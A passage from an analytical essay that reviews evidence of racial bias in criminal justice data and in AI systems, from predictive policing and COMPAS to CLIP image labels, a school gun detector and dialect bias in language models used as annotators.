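Lum and Isaac applied PredPol's method to Oakland's drug crime reports for 2010, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports that they found 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than elsewhere. They compared the police data with separate estimates of where drug users lived. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a summary by HRDAG, the human rights group where both researchers worked,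 concludes that the algorithm would have sent police back to communities they were already over-policing.

They also simulated what would follow if police found additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them. It recommended those places more and more.

One could object that people don't always buy or carry drugs near home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) answers that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than selling to happen near home. This is only a partial defence, since police also find drugs on people far from home. But the second result doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. Even data that represented crime accurately at the start would become unrepresentative if extra patrols led to extra records.

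The simulation can't show what would have happened in Oakland, where officers might have ignored the forecasts. A feedback loop also doesn't explain how a disparity began. Explaining that requires evidence about earlier policing, such as Rios's fieldwork in the same city.

### Encounters that leave no record

Records of police stops can also hide bias when officers stop people partly because of their race and researchers look only at the people they stopped (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020, *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*).

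Suppose officers see 100 Black men and 100 white men in similar situations. Ten men in each group are committing a serious crime, and officers stop all of them. They also stop 40 of the other Black men for something trivial, but none of the other white men. They use force against six of the ten Black men committing serious crimes, two of the 40 Black men stopped for something trivial, and five of the ten white men. The files then show force in 8 of 50 stops of Black men (16%) and 5 of 10 stops of white men (50%). A researcher would conclude that police treat white men more harshly, although officers used force on eight of the 100 Black men they saw and only five of the 100 white men. Statistical controls often can't correct this error, because the files contain nothing about the white men officers didn't stop.

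Knox and colleagues applied the point to New York's records for 2003 to 2013. An analysis that assumed no bias in stops would imply that officers handcuffed 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race, and that 10% of the force used against Black and Hispanic people was discriminatory. Knox and colleagues estimated that officers handcuffed about 56,000 people because of their race, and that 39% of the force was discriminatory.

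These corrections rest on assumptions that the records can't fully test. They assume that officers report every use of force and never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a Black or Hispanic person go. They also assume that stops made only because of race are, on average, no more violent than stops that officers would make regardless. Above all, they require an outside estimate of the share of stops that were discriminatory, which Knox and colleagues took from earlier research and set at about a third. *Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2026) reports that a coding error had given Black civilians the value meant for Hispanic civilians (0.35 instead of 0.32). Correcting the error changed some estimates slightly but did not change the conclusions.

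A similar problem could affect the 16-state comparison of violent crime. If officers in Black neighbourhoods recorded more scuffles as assaults than officers elsewhere, the average recorded assault there would be less serious and less likely to lead to an arrest, and Black offenders would seem to be treated leniently. Murder is less open to this distortion because police have little discretion over whether to record a killing.

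### An estimate of bias in COMPAS

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, tried to measure racial bias directly in the COMPAS data that ProPublica published. They report that the average Black person received a risk score 12% to 19% higher than people of other races with the same recorded characteristics, such as criminal history. The gap was 5% to 9% for Hispanic people.

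The range reflects three methods. The first gives extra weight to under-represented kinds of people until the Black and non-Black groups look alike in age and other respects. The second discards people who have no close counterpart in the other group. The third, called a causal forest, repeatedly splits the data into sets of similar people and compares scores within each set. All three estimate roughly

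average over *x* of [mean score for Black people with traits *x* − mean score for others with traits *x*]

Calling this difference an effect of race requires assuming that *x* includes everything else that affects the score and differs between the groups, and that both groups include people with every combination of traits. The similar results don't test the first assumption, because each method adjusts only for recorded traits. If COMPAS relies on facts missing from the public file, perhaps about a defendant's friends or family, all three methods would attribute the effect of those facts to race.

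The estimate could also be too low. In the example of the two districts, a man from the heavily patrolled one might have four arrests for the same conduct that led to two for a man in the other. Comparing him with other people who have four arrests treats the extra two as a real difference in behaviour, so the estimate leaves out part of the bias that a critic of policing would count.

Either way, the 12% to 19% concerns scores that COMPAS gave, so it can't be used to measure how far rearrest misstates reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, because reliable data exist only on arrests. That is too strong for violent crime, since Beck's figures come from victims rather than arrest records. They are right that nobody has a count of all crime. Their main argument still holds. If rearrest is a biased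 measure, a fairer model that predicts rearrest less well isn't necessarily worse at predicting crime.

### Whether any "criminal" label is neutral

In 2020 Harrisburg University announced software that it said could tell from a photograph of a face whether someone was a criminal, "with 80% accuracy and with no racial bias". The Coalition for Critical Technology responded with an open letter to Springer, the expected publisher of the research. Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality* reports around 1,700 signatories. They asked Springer to withdraw its offer of publication and condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and asked all publishers to refuse similar studies. In VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*, Springer said that it had never accepted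 the paper, and that an editor had decided to reject it six days before the date of the letter.

The letter drew on research about unequal treatment by police and courts. Vice's *Over 1000 AI Experts Condemn Racist Algorithms That Claim to Predict Crime* quotes its statement that the data "reflect who police choose to arrest" and how judges choose to rule. The signatories concluded that no system could identify criminality without racial bias, because "the category of 'criminality' itself is racially biased". In Biometric Update's *Scientists, sociologists speak out against biometrics research that allegedly predicts criminals*, signatory Sonja Solomun says that criminality is a social construct that nobody can measure.

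Every crime is a social construct in the sense that legislators define it, but police could still enforce the law equally. Whether they do depends on the offence. The table combines Baughman's clearance estimates, the arrest rates from the 16 states, and Blumstein's measure for 2011.

| Offence | Offences cleared | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested | *X* (arrest to prison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
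| Murder | 62% | 73% | 67% | 1.04 |
| Rape | 6% | 27% | 25% | 0.85 |
| Robbery | 14% | 36% | 19% | 0.72 |
| Aggravated assault | 37% | 62% | 44% | 0.61 |
| Burglary | 6% | No figure | No figure | 0.61 |
| Drug offences | No figure | No figure | No figure | 0.54 |

None of these figures separates men from women, so they can't test for a bias specific to Black men.

Murder is the clearest exception to the letter's claim. Police arrest most known murderers, at similar rates for both races, and the Black share is no larger among people imprisoned for murder than among those arrested for it. A label based on murder arrests misses many killers, but it appears to miss them at roughly similar rates for both races. Once police know of a rape, arrest rates are also similar by race, but so few rapes lead to an arrest that the label is a poor record of who commits them.

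In the 16 states, arrest records for robbery and aggravated assault would understate Black offending relative to white offending. This supports the claim that the labels are biased, but not the usual account of how. The disparity reverses after arrest, so a label based on imprisonment could overstate Black offending relative to white offending even though a label based on arrest would understate it.

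The letter's argument fits drug offences best, because police choose where to look for them and the racial gap widens further between arrest and imprisonment. A model trained on drug arrests largely learns where police have patrolled.

A general label such as "criminal" combines all these offences, so its bias depends on the mix. A city that doubled its drug patrols would change who counted as a criminal even if nobody behaved differently. The signatories were therefore right about the broad category that the Harrisburg researchers wanted to predict. Their claim is too sweeping if it means that every label taken from criminal justice records is biased to the same degree or in the same direction. Commentators on the 1890 prison figures made the opposite mistake by assuming that such records had no bias.

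The case against predicting crime from faces holds however this question is settled. Suppose a developer had perfect labels, one person in 100 had committed the crime in question, and the software correctly classified 80% of offenders and 80% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 80 of the 100 offenders and 1,980 of the 9,900 others, so 96% of those flagged would be innocent. If Black men were over-represented among the offenders in the training data, the software could improve its guesses by using skin colour, and innocent Black men would then be over-represented among the 1,980 innocent people flagged.

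## Crime words and Black faces in image data

In the largest image collections, captions from web pages serve as labels. Most of the people who wrote them weren't trying to label anything, whereas a police officer who makes an arrest means to accuse somebody.

### Captions as labels

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on images paired with text. One part of the model turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each text. Training adjusts both parts so that an image's numbers are close to those of its own text and far from those of other texts. To sort new photographs, a user writes a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a criminal", and the model picks the closest sentence for each photograph. Unlike the Harrisburg researchers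 whose work prompted the 2020 open letter, CLIP's developers did not set out to detect criminals, so any link the model makes between a face and the word "criminal" is a by-product of training.

OpenAI kept its training data private, so outside researchers mostly study a public imitation called LAION. LAION's makers took images and their captions from an archive of the web and used a CLIP model, rather than human annotators, to discard pairs that didn't match.

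A news editor who prints a police photograph beside a report of an arrest in effect labels the face in it, as does a stock-photo agency that files a picture of a man in a hood under "thief". In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) found that drawing a circle around a person made CLIP more likely to classify the image as showing a missing person or a suspected murderer. They suspect, but can't confirm, that CLIP learned this from police footage and missing-person reports in which people were circled. A model could learn to associate Black faces with crime in the same way if the web, like older television news, shows a disproportionate number of Black suspects.

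### OpenAI's test in 2021

Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, ran the first well-known test of crime labels. They had CLIP sort photographs of faces into 21 categories. Fourteen combined a race with a gender, four were non-human ("animal" and three kinds of ape), and three were about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP put 16.5% of men's faces and 9.8% of women's faces into the crime categories.

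The results by race don't fit the usual account. CLIP gave crime labels to 24.9% of white faces and 16.4% of Black faces. The racist animal labels did fall most heavily on Black faces, at about 14%. (They have since nearly disappeared from tests of this kind. *DataComp* (2023) reports a rate of at most 0.1% for any group in newer models.)

The list of categories may explain why white faces received more crime labels. People who write captions often mention that someone is Black but seldom that someone is white, so "white man" may have matched some white men's faces less well than "criminal" did. This is a guess, but the list clearly affected the labels given to young people. When Agarwal and colleagues added "child" to it, far fewer people under 20 received a crime or animal label.

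### From 400 million pairs to two billion

*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) reports the result that researchers most often connect with the criminalisation of Black men. It compares two models of identical design, one trained on 400 million LAION image-text pairs and the other on about two billion. The test images came from the Chicago Face Database, which contains standard portraits of 597 people who stated their own race and gender. Everyone wears the same grey T-shirt against a plain background, so clothes and surroundings can't explain a difference between groups.

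The model's average score for "criminal" rose from 0.22 to 0.65 for Black men's faces and from 0.22 to 0.45 for Black women's. To see what such a score means, let *c* be the similarity between a face and the sentence for one category. The score for category *j* is

*s*(*j*) = exp(100 *c*(*j*)) / sum of exp(100 *c*(*k*)) over all categories *k*

Each face's scores always add up to one, divided among "human being", the four animal categories and the three crime categories. Multiplying the similarities by 100 also turns small differences into large ones. If a face has a similarity of 0.24 to "criminal" and 0.23 to "suspicious person", and the other similarities are much lower, the scores are 0.73 and 0.27. A score therefore measures how close a sentence is to the face compared with the other seven, and it can be high even if none of the eight fits well. "Human being" is also an unusual caption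 for a portrait, so the only innocent human category may have matched the faces poorly.

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for every group. The table shows how often "criminal" was the large model's top category, and the percentage-point change in the shares of the two other main categories as the training data grew.

| Group | "Criminal", 400 million pairs | "Criminal", 2 billion pairs | Change in "suspicious person" | Change in "human being" |
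|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 12% | 77% | −65 | +1 |
| Latino men | 2% | 71% | −75 | +6 |
| White men | 8% | 61% | −52 | −2 |
| Asian men | 0% | 29% | −79 | +50 |
| Black women | 21% | 41% | −5 | −15 |
| Latina women | 4% | 39% | +5 | −41 |
| White women | 2% | 23% | +34 | −56 |
| Asian women | 0% | 7% | −18 | +11 |

Nearly all of the fivefold increase in "criminal" labels for Black men that Birhane and colleagues emphasise was a shift from "suspicious person", arguably a milder accusation. The share of Black men who received either label hardly changed, because it was already very high. White women had the largest increase in the two labels combined, at about 55 percentage points.

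Whether more data strengthens or weakens the association also depends on the model's size. In the two smaller designs for which the 2024 paper gives full results, more data made the label "criminal" less common for Black men; it fell from 89% to 49% in one and from 99% to 80% in the other.

The racial gap is much more consistent. In every combination of the three designs and two amounts of data, Black men received "criminal" more often than white men, and Black women more often than white women. This is good evidence that these models link Black faces with the word.

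It isn't evidence of a special bias against Black men. The four-group difference used for the experiments on perceived threat is, for the large model trained on two billion pairs,

(77 − 61) − (41 − 23) = −2 percentage points

Race made about as much difference for women as for men. In the other five cases the figure ranges from −62 to +39 and is negative in three. The 100% limit on shares distorts some of these values, but they show no steady pattern. In its headline announcing the research, the Mozilla Foundation, which employs Birhane, said that racist outputs grow "especially against Black men". Black men had the highest share in the large model, but the share for Latino men rose more.

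Both papers relate the results to the history of slavery, segregation and mass incarceration. They also claim that Black men commit crimes at a far lower rate than white people, but for violent crime this conflicts with the victim survey described earlier. The test does not depend on this claim, because a portrait gives no grounds for calling anyone a criminal.

The test does not link that history to the captions. The 2023 paper did examine captions, using a hate speech detector that flagged 0.30% of those sampled from the smaller collection and 0.34% of those from the larger. The increase is small, and the extra flagged captions needn't have accompanied pictures of Black people. The makers of LAION had also accepted looser matches between image and text in the larger collection, lowering the required similarity from 0.30 to 0.28.

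Birhane and colleagues admit that their results are brittle and that choosing different categories or a different model could reverse them. They also noticed that scores for "criminal" were highly correlated with the width of a face relative to its height and with the prominence of the cheekbones. The models may therefore be responding partly to face shape, and its effect would need to be separated from that of race.

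### Who appears beside crime words

The missing link requires a count of who appears in the pictures and what the captions contain. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) supplied one in October 2025 with *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used software to find about 200 million people in the smaller LAION collection and to guess each person's gender and race or ethnicity from their appearance. Then they picked out the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime words and calculated, for each group,

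change = (group's share of images with crime words / group's share of all images) − 1

| Group | Change |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Men | +57% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| East Asian | −22% |
| White | −22% |

This is the best direct evidence that web captions connect Black people with crime more than they do white people. It comes from the training data themselves, so the forced choice that complicates the Chicago test doesn't affect it. The race labels are uncertain, but two people who checked a sample agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the software.

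A caption can contain a crime word even when the person in the picture is not a criminal. The list includes "prosecution", "acquittal" and "corruption", so a photograph of a lawyer or a campaigning politician could count. It also includes "assault" and "battery", which appear in captions about assault rifles and phone batteries. The word "terrorist", also on the list, and war photography may each account for part of the figure for Middle Eastern people.

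The figure for Middle Eastern people is four times the one for Black people, which is difficult to account for with an explanation specific to Black men. Convict leasing and the American war on drugs can't explain why captions connect Middle Eastern people with crime. Separate stereotypes, one about terrorism and one about street crime, may have produced the two associations. Or both may come from a single habit, such as news sites showing some groups mainly when something violent has happened. The criminalisation of Black men would then be one example of a broader pattern in how the media choose pictures.

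Girrbach and colleagues counted crime words separately by race and by gender, so their figures can't show whether there is an association specific to Black men. If being male and being Black affected the captions independently, Black men would appear beside crime words about 2.4 times as often as expected (1.57 × 1.51). Only a figure well above that would suggest a specific association.

A second analysis did combine race and gender, looking for topics in descriptions of each person. "Assault" was among the 20 topics most associated with Black men, and no crime topic was on the list for Black women. But a model wrote those descriptions, and most of the other topics on the men's list were sports, including American football and rugby. The model may have described tackles as assaults.

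There is good evidence that captions contribute to gender bias in models, but for race this remains an assumption. Girrbach and colleagues measured the share of women in images captioned with words such as "sailor" and how strongly a trained model linked each word to women. The share of women predicted 60–70% of the variation in the models' gender bias. The same analysis was inconclusive for race because too few captions in the collection paired the words with people who weren't white.

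Arrest photographs would be the most direct way for criminalisation to affect these data. If local news sites publish them, any racial bias in drug arrests enters the image collection too. Researchers could test this by counting the police photographs in LAION and recalculating the figures without them.

### Pointing at "the suspicious person"

A newer kind of model points to whatever part of a picture a user names. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, October 2026) audited one such model, SteerViT, using grids of four artificial portraits that were identical except for race. SteerViT selected the Black person 33 percentage points more often when prompted with "the suspicious person" than with "the person".

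That is the most extreme figure for one phrase. The wording matters a great deal. With "find suspicious person", the model selected the Black person slightly less often than with the equivalent neutral prompt. Azizi and colleagues rely more on comparing 14 crime prompts with 28 occupations, because some occupations also made the model more likely to select the Black person. The model selected the Black person 9.2 points more often for crime prompts than for occupations on the artificial portraits, and 4.7 points more often on real faces arranged the same way. On ordinary photographs of several people, the gap was 2.6 points, which is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

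SteerViT has to pick someone, just as the models in the Chicago test had to choose a category. Azizi and colleagues trained a version with an option to give no answer, which it usually used for words such as "criminal". When they added only this option, the preference for the Black person remained as strong as before. The preference nearly disappeared when they also trained the model to treat the four people alike. So, at least in this model, being forced to choose didn't create the bias.

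The origin of the bias is harder to explain. The words "criminal", "thief" and "terrorist" appear in none of the 2.3 million phrases used to teach SteerViT to point, so no caption in that set could have linked them with Black people. The model's ready-made text encoder placed crime words no closer to "Black" than it placed occupations. Azizi and colleagues traced the preference to the last two of the six layers that combine the text with the image. They conclude that training created the association in those layers without any example of it.

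A model can therefore show a racial association even when the data used to train it for its task contains no matching label. All seven versions of SteerViT showed this bias, but four other models that locate people from a description did not when tested on the same pictures, so it is not common to every model that learns from images and text.

SteerViT also tends to associate Black women with masculinity. Among four women who differed only in race, it selected the Black woman 76% of the time when given "the man", compared with 38% when given "the person". If image models link masculinity with crime, as the newspapers that wrote about "colored Amazons" did, a bias that began as a stereotype of men could also affect women. Comparing results for men and women would then understate the bias.

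### Matched pictures with no overall gap

In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) asked four chatbots that accept images to judge whole scenes. They used an image generator to make sets of four nearly identical pictures, one each of a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Ten of the scenes had both a criminal and an innocent reading. A person at a window could be a burglar or the owner of the house, and someone in a ski mask could be a robber or a skier. Each chatbot had to choose between the two readings three times for each picture.

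None of the four showed a statistically significant difference between Black and white people. In this test, the models had an innocent option that suited the scene, and they could decline to choose, which they did for about 7% to 22% of the pictures. This makes the test fairer than the eight-category one, and its result is evidence against the idea that image models generally label Black people as criminals.

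The test can't rule out a modest bias, however. Each model gave only 60 answers for each race, so the test was likely to detect a gap only if it was around 25 percentage points or more. Azizi and colleagues built some of their grids from the same collection of pictures and found a gap of 5 points in SteerViT. The test would have been very unlikely to detect a gap that size in the chatbots' answers.

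Fraser and Kiritchenko then asked the chatbots to describe the ten scenes and write stories about them, and found clear bias against Black men or Black women in three. When the person wore an orange prison jumpsuit, all four chatbots used crime words for the Black man, three for the white man, two for the Black woman and none for the white woman. One chatbot wrote that the white woman's orange suit made her feel like "a hard worker and professional". In the ski mask scene, however, one chatbot described only the white man as a criminal.

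These examples come from only a few scenes and from 2023 models, but they suggest that a multiple-choice question can miss a stereotype that appears when a model writes its own answer. In two of the scenes, one chatbot also described a gun that wasn't there for the Black subjects.

### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a gun detection system called Omnilert flagged a bag of Doritos as a firearm outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, a student, was eating the crisps with three friends after football practice. All four are Black, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). In November 2026 they sued the company, the school authorities and the police. They allege that officers arrived with guns drawn, made them kneel, and handcuffed and searched them.

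The known facts don't yet show that the software behaved like Payne's students in the weapon experiments. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that it searches camera footage for objects shaped like guns and doesn't try to identify people. This makes a racial effect less obvious, but doesn't exclude one. If its training pictures showed guns mostly in Black men's hands, the detector could have learned to treat such hands as evidence of a gun.

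A useful test for racial bias in a detector is to compare the share of harmless objects it flags for each group. The race of the students it wrongly flags is not enough on its own, because a detector that ignored race would also make mistakes about Black students. If 80% of the students who pass a school's cameras are Black and the system raises ten false alarms a year, about eight would involve Black students even if it treated everyone alike.

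Such mistakes are presumably rare, so *f* is hard to measure from real alarms. If the system flagged one harmless object in 10,000 for white students and two in 10,000 for Black students, researchers would need about 235,000 observations of each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A staged test would be much more efficient. Actors of different races and genders could hold the same bag in the same pose, under the same cameras and lighting, and researchers could compare the confidence scores instead of waiting for alarms. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that the system gave the bag a confidence score of 90%. The test would show whether the score would have been the same if a white student had held the bag.

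A racial gap in those scores could still have more than one cause. Cameras may capture less detail around dark skin in poor evening light, and a gap caused by this would affect men and women alike and shrink in daylight. If the model has learned to associate Black men with guns, the gap should be larger for men and persist in good light.

People also made decisions after the software did. The complaint says that Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and passed it on. Matthews reports that the alert had already been cancelled when the police came, and Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, quotes the allegation that the schools had "no standards or protocols" against false alerts. A missed cancellation can be explained without a stereotype. To find out whether race affected the reviewers, researchers could show them the same flagged image with only the student's appearance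 changed. To find out whether it affected the police, they could compare this response with how officers approached white students after similar alerts. Race could have influenced the decision to draw guns even if the detector works the same way for every student.

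## Language models as judges and annotators

Language models now assign many of the labels that crowdworkers once did. For example, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini to sort texts that other language models had written into hateful and non-hateful. On an older collection that people had labelled, gpt-5-mini's labels matched the human ones for 86.4% of the texts. It marked 748 texts as hateful that people had labelled non-hateful, and did the reverse for only 270.

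An overall agreement rate can't show whether such mistakes are label noise or label bias against texts in African American English (AAE).

Nobody knows whether the people who labelled the Founta tweets, almost half of them in Venezuela, held an American stereotype, but a language model used as an annotator has probably learned one from its training text. Models are also easier to test than people, because researchers can give a model the same content thousands of times and change only the dialect.

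### One statement in two dialects

Psychologists developed the matched-guise technique to study attitudes to speech. People hear recordings in two languages or dialects, often by the same speaker, and judge what the speaker is like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted it for language models. They inserted a tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how probable the model made each possible next word. One tweet began "I be so happy", and its Standard American English (SAE) version began "I am so happy". A word's association with AAE is the average, over all the pairs, of

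log [*P*(word | AAE version) / *P*(word | SAE version)]

If the probability of "aggressive" were 0.3% after the AAE version and 0.2% after the SAE version, the score would be 0.41, even though the model would hardly ever write the word in either case. The method can therefore detect associations that rarely appear in a model's answers.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) with translations into Standardized American English, and unrelated tweets in each dialect. The adjectives the models associated most strongly with AAE included "lazy", "stupid", "dirty" and "aggressive".

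They then gave the models two hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. In the first, the defendant was accused of an unspecified crime, and the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. In the second, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models imposed a death sentence rather than life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for SAE.

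The task was artificial, as a conviction rate of 62% without any real evidence shows. The figures also combine the translated tweets with the unrelated ones, so differences in topic may have contributed to the gap between dialects, although Hofmann and colleagues report similar results for both kinds. GPT-2 and RoBERTa, both from 2019, supplied 36 of the 48 sets of results behind the conviction rates. But every model tested, including GPT-4, had a higher conviction rate for AAE.

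When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only favourable adjectives, such as "brilliant", but they associated only unfavourable ones with AAE. Developers had trained both models with human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and further training favours the kinds they prefer. To see what this changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without it. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, while those for AAE speakers rose only from −1.15 to −1.03.

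The gap between the two grew from about 1.4 to 2.1, so roughly two-thirds of it existed before the feedback. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism because they know about it, while mockery of the dialect stays in the training text. Other parts of training may add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research showing that filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American language from training collections. It also reports that reward models, which score outputs during feedback training, often give AAE lower scores than other text.

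### Nineteen models and four million judgements

Törnberg's tests are closer to real annotation because the models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts. Between January and March 2026, 19 models from nine organisations gave more than 4 million answers, all but about 144,000 of them in an experiment on names. Törnberg took short self-introductions, such as one by somebody who enjoys quiet moments at home, and replaced a typically white name with a typically Black one of the same gender. The dialect experiment used 15 introductions and 20 messages, each written in SAE and then rewritten with AAE features such as "ain't" and habitual "be".

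The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points, averaged over the 19 models.

| Judgement | Black name instead of white name | AAE instead of SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Intelligent | No figure | −17.9 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Poor | +0.5 | +7.8 |
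| Angry | No figure | +15.3 |
| Toxic | Not asked | +9.1 |
| Aggressive | +1.2 | No figure |
| Prison | +0.2 | No figure |
| Drug user | +0.2 | No figure |

All 19 models showed an increase in "angry" labels, and the increase was statistically significant in nine of them. Eighteen models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average difference was tiny and significant in only one model.

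On hireability, every model favoured Black names and penalised African American English (AAE). Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected, and even overcorrected, for discrimination by name because auditors test for it so often. Auditors who test only names could therefore conclude that a model is fair to Black applicants, even though it would mark down the same applicants for writing in AAE.

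The dialect results come from only 35 pairs of texts, and the messages used to test anger and toxicity all expressed confrontation or frustration. The gap might be smaller for harmless small talk. But a moderation dataset contains many tense messages, and if an average model labelled 1,000 messages like the test ones in each dialect, it would mark about 91 more as toxic in AAE than in the other dialect.

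Human annotators often disagree, so a majority vote can cancel out some individual biases. A vote among several language models would do much less to remove this bias, because 18 of the 19 models Törnberg tested are biased in the same direction. The 19 included GPT-5-mini, which labelled the hate speech collection.

### A criminal stereotype or a low opinion of the dialect

Törnberg's questions about prison and drug use come closest to testing the criminal stereotype, but names hardly affected the models' answers. Only six of the 19 models linked Black names with prison more often, and one of those six accounts for more than half of the average difference.

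For dialect, Törnberg reports answers to these questions for only one model, Llama 4 Maverick. It linked 22% of the AAE introductions with prison and 26.9% with drug use, compared with none and 0.4% of the SAE introductions. The introductions had the same content in both dialects, so this is strong evidence that Maverick associates AAE with crime, but Törnberg presents it as an extreme case. It also found a professional tone in 94% of the SAE introductions and in none of the AAE ones.

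Across all 19 models, the largest penalties concern professionalism and education, not anger or toxicity. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found a similar pattern when three models rated matched tweets on 12 traits. The gaps were largest for how articulate, incoherent and unsophisticated a tweet seemed, and smaller for aggression.

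People also seem to make these judgements together. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners heard a Black speaker give an alibi. When he spoke AAE, they thought him more criminal, less educated, less comprehensible and more working class. As with human annotators, contempt for AAE as bad English could explain all these judgements. A general tendency to give AAE speakers the less favourable answer could likewise explain the higher conviction rates.

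Hofmann and colleagues repeated their tests with Appalachian English and with text containing random errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could account for the stereotypes.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, compared AAE with two Nigerian varieties. They gave ten models 260 sentences in each variety and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For a neighbour, "shady" was 74% more likely after AAE than after SAE. After Nigerian Pidgin, the largest increase was for "foreign" for a neighbour (135%) and "corrupt" for a tenant (68%). Abdullah and Orji connect the words for AAE with the criminalisation of Black Americans, and those for Pidgin with stereotypes of Nigerians as fraudsters and outsiders. A general bias against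 non-standard English should have produced much the same words for both varieties.

However, the effects were small. As a control, Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialects with trivial differences, such as liking red or blue, and the effects of dialect were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the effects of these differences. In some cases, two opposite words both became more likely, such as "dirty" and "clean" for a roommate who wrote in AAE, which is odd if the model has a clear representation of that person.

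Abdullah and Orji also found that the models tended to give more negative adjectives to the varieties whose wording they predicted least well. The correlation was 0.92, but it is based on four varieties, so it could easily be due to chance. If the correlation is real, some of the penalty may come from unfamiliarity with the dialect, which is also a rival explanation for the human labels on tweets.

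The criminal stereotype is about Black people, so it also matters whether the models treat AAE as a sign of race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled that the user was Black through a name, a direct statement, earlier conversations or AAE, and measured how each cue changed the answers. The changes caused by names and by direct statements correlated at about 0.84, while those caused by AAE correlated with the changes from the other cues at only 0.49 on average.

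Tonneau and colleagues conclude that models respond to features of language more than to stable racial categories. If African American English (AAE) affected the answers only by revealing that the user was Black, stating the user's race should have changed them in much the same way. But training that suppresses bias only when a prompt mentions race would also produce a gap between the effects of dialect and stated race. GPT-3 already showed this gap, which suggests that feedback training isn't the whole reason, although filtering the training text could have had the same effect earlier.

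This evidence suggests that language models have learned a broad prejudice against AAE that includes an association with crime. The trials and Maverick's answers about prison are direct evidence of that association. Labels such as "angry" and "toxic" are weaker evidence, because a general prejudice against the dialect could also produce them.

### Black men and Black women

AAE grammar doesn't reveal a writer's gender, so none of the dialect experiments can identify a bias specific to Black men. Törnberg's experiment on names could, because it used 20 male and 20 female names for each group. The published results combine the male and female names, but the data are public, so anyone could calculate the four-group difference for "aggressive" or "prison".

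Research on adultification, the tendency to treat Black girls as older and more mature than they are, offers a contrast. For *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) asked four models to invent profiles of two girls, one with a typically white name and one with a typically Black name, such as Erin and Latasha, and to decide which of two consequences each should receive. When both girls had misbehaved at school, GPT-4o chose suspension over detention for the Black girl more often than for the white girl, with a gap of 16 percentage points. The gap for the largest Llama model was 14 points.

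In another scenario, one girl had committed a minor crime and the other had been wrongly accused. None of the four models was significantly more likely to choose the Black girl as the culprit. Castleman and Korolova suggest that developers may have worked harder to remove bias about crime because regulators pay more attention to it. If so, asking a model directly who is guilty is a poor way to find the stereotype, which may be more visible in decisions about punishment.

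The harsher school punishments show that bias in these models isn't confined to men. But the study included no boys, so it can't show whether Black boys would have fared worse.

Two studies of employment did compare men and women. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) had a GPT model score CVs that differed in the applicant's name. Compared with white men, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to be hired, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black women 1.7 points more likely. The four-group difference is

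(−1.4 − 0) − (1.7 − 1.4) = −1.7 percentage points

This is a small bias against Black men in particular. It fits the criminal stereotype, but other prejudices could explain it, as with the employers in Pager's study.

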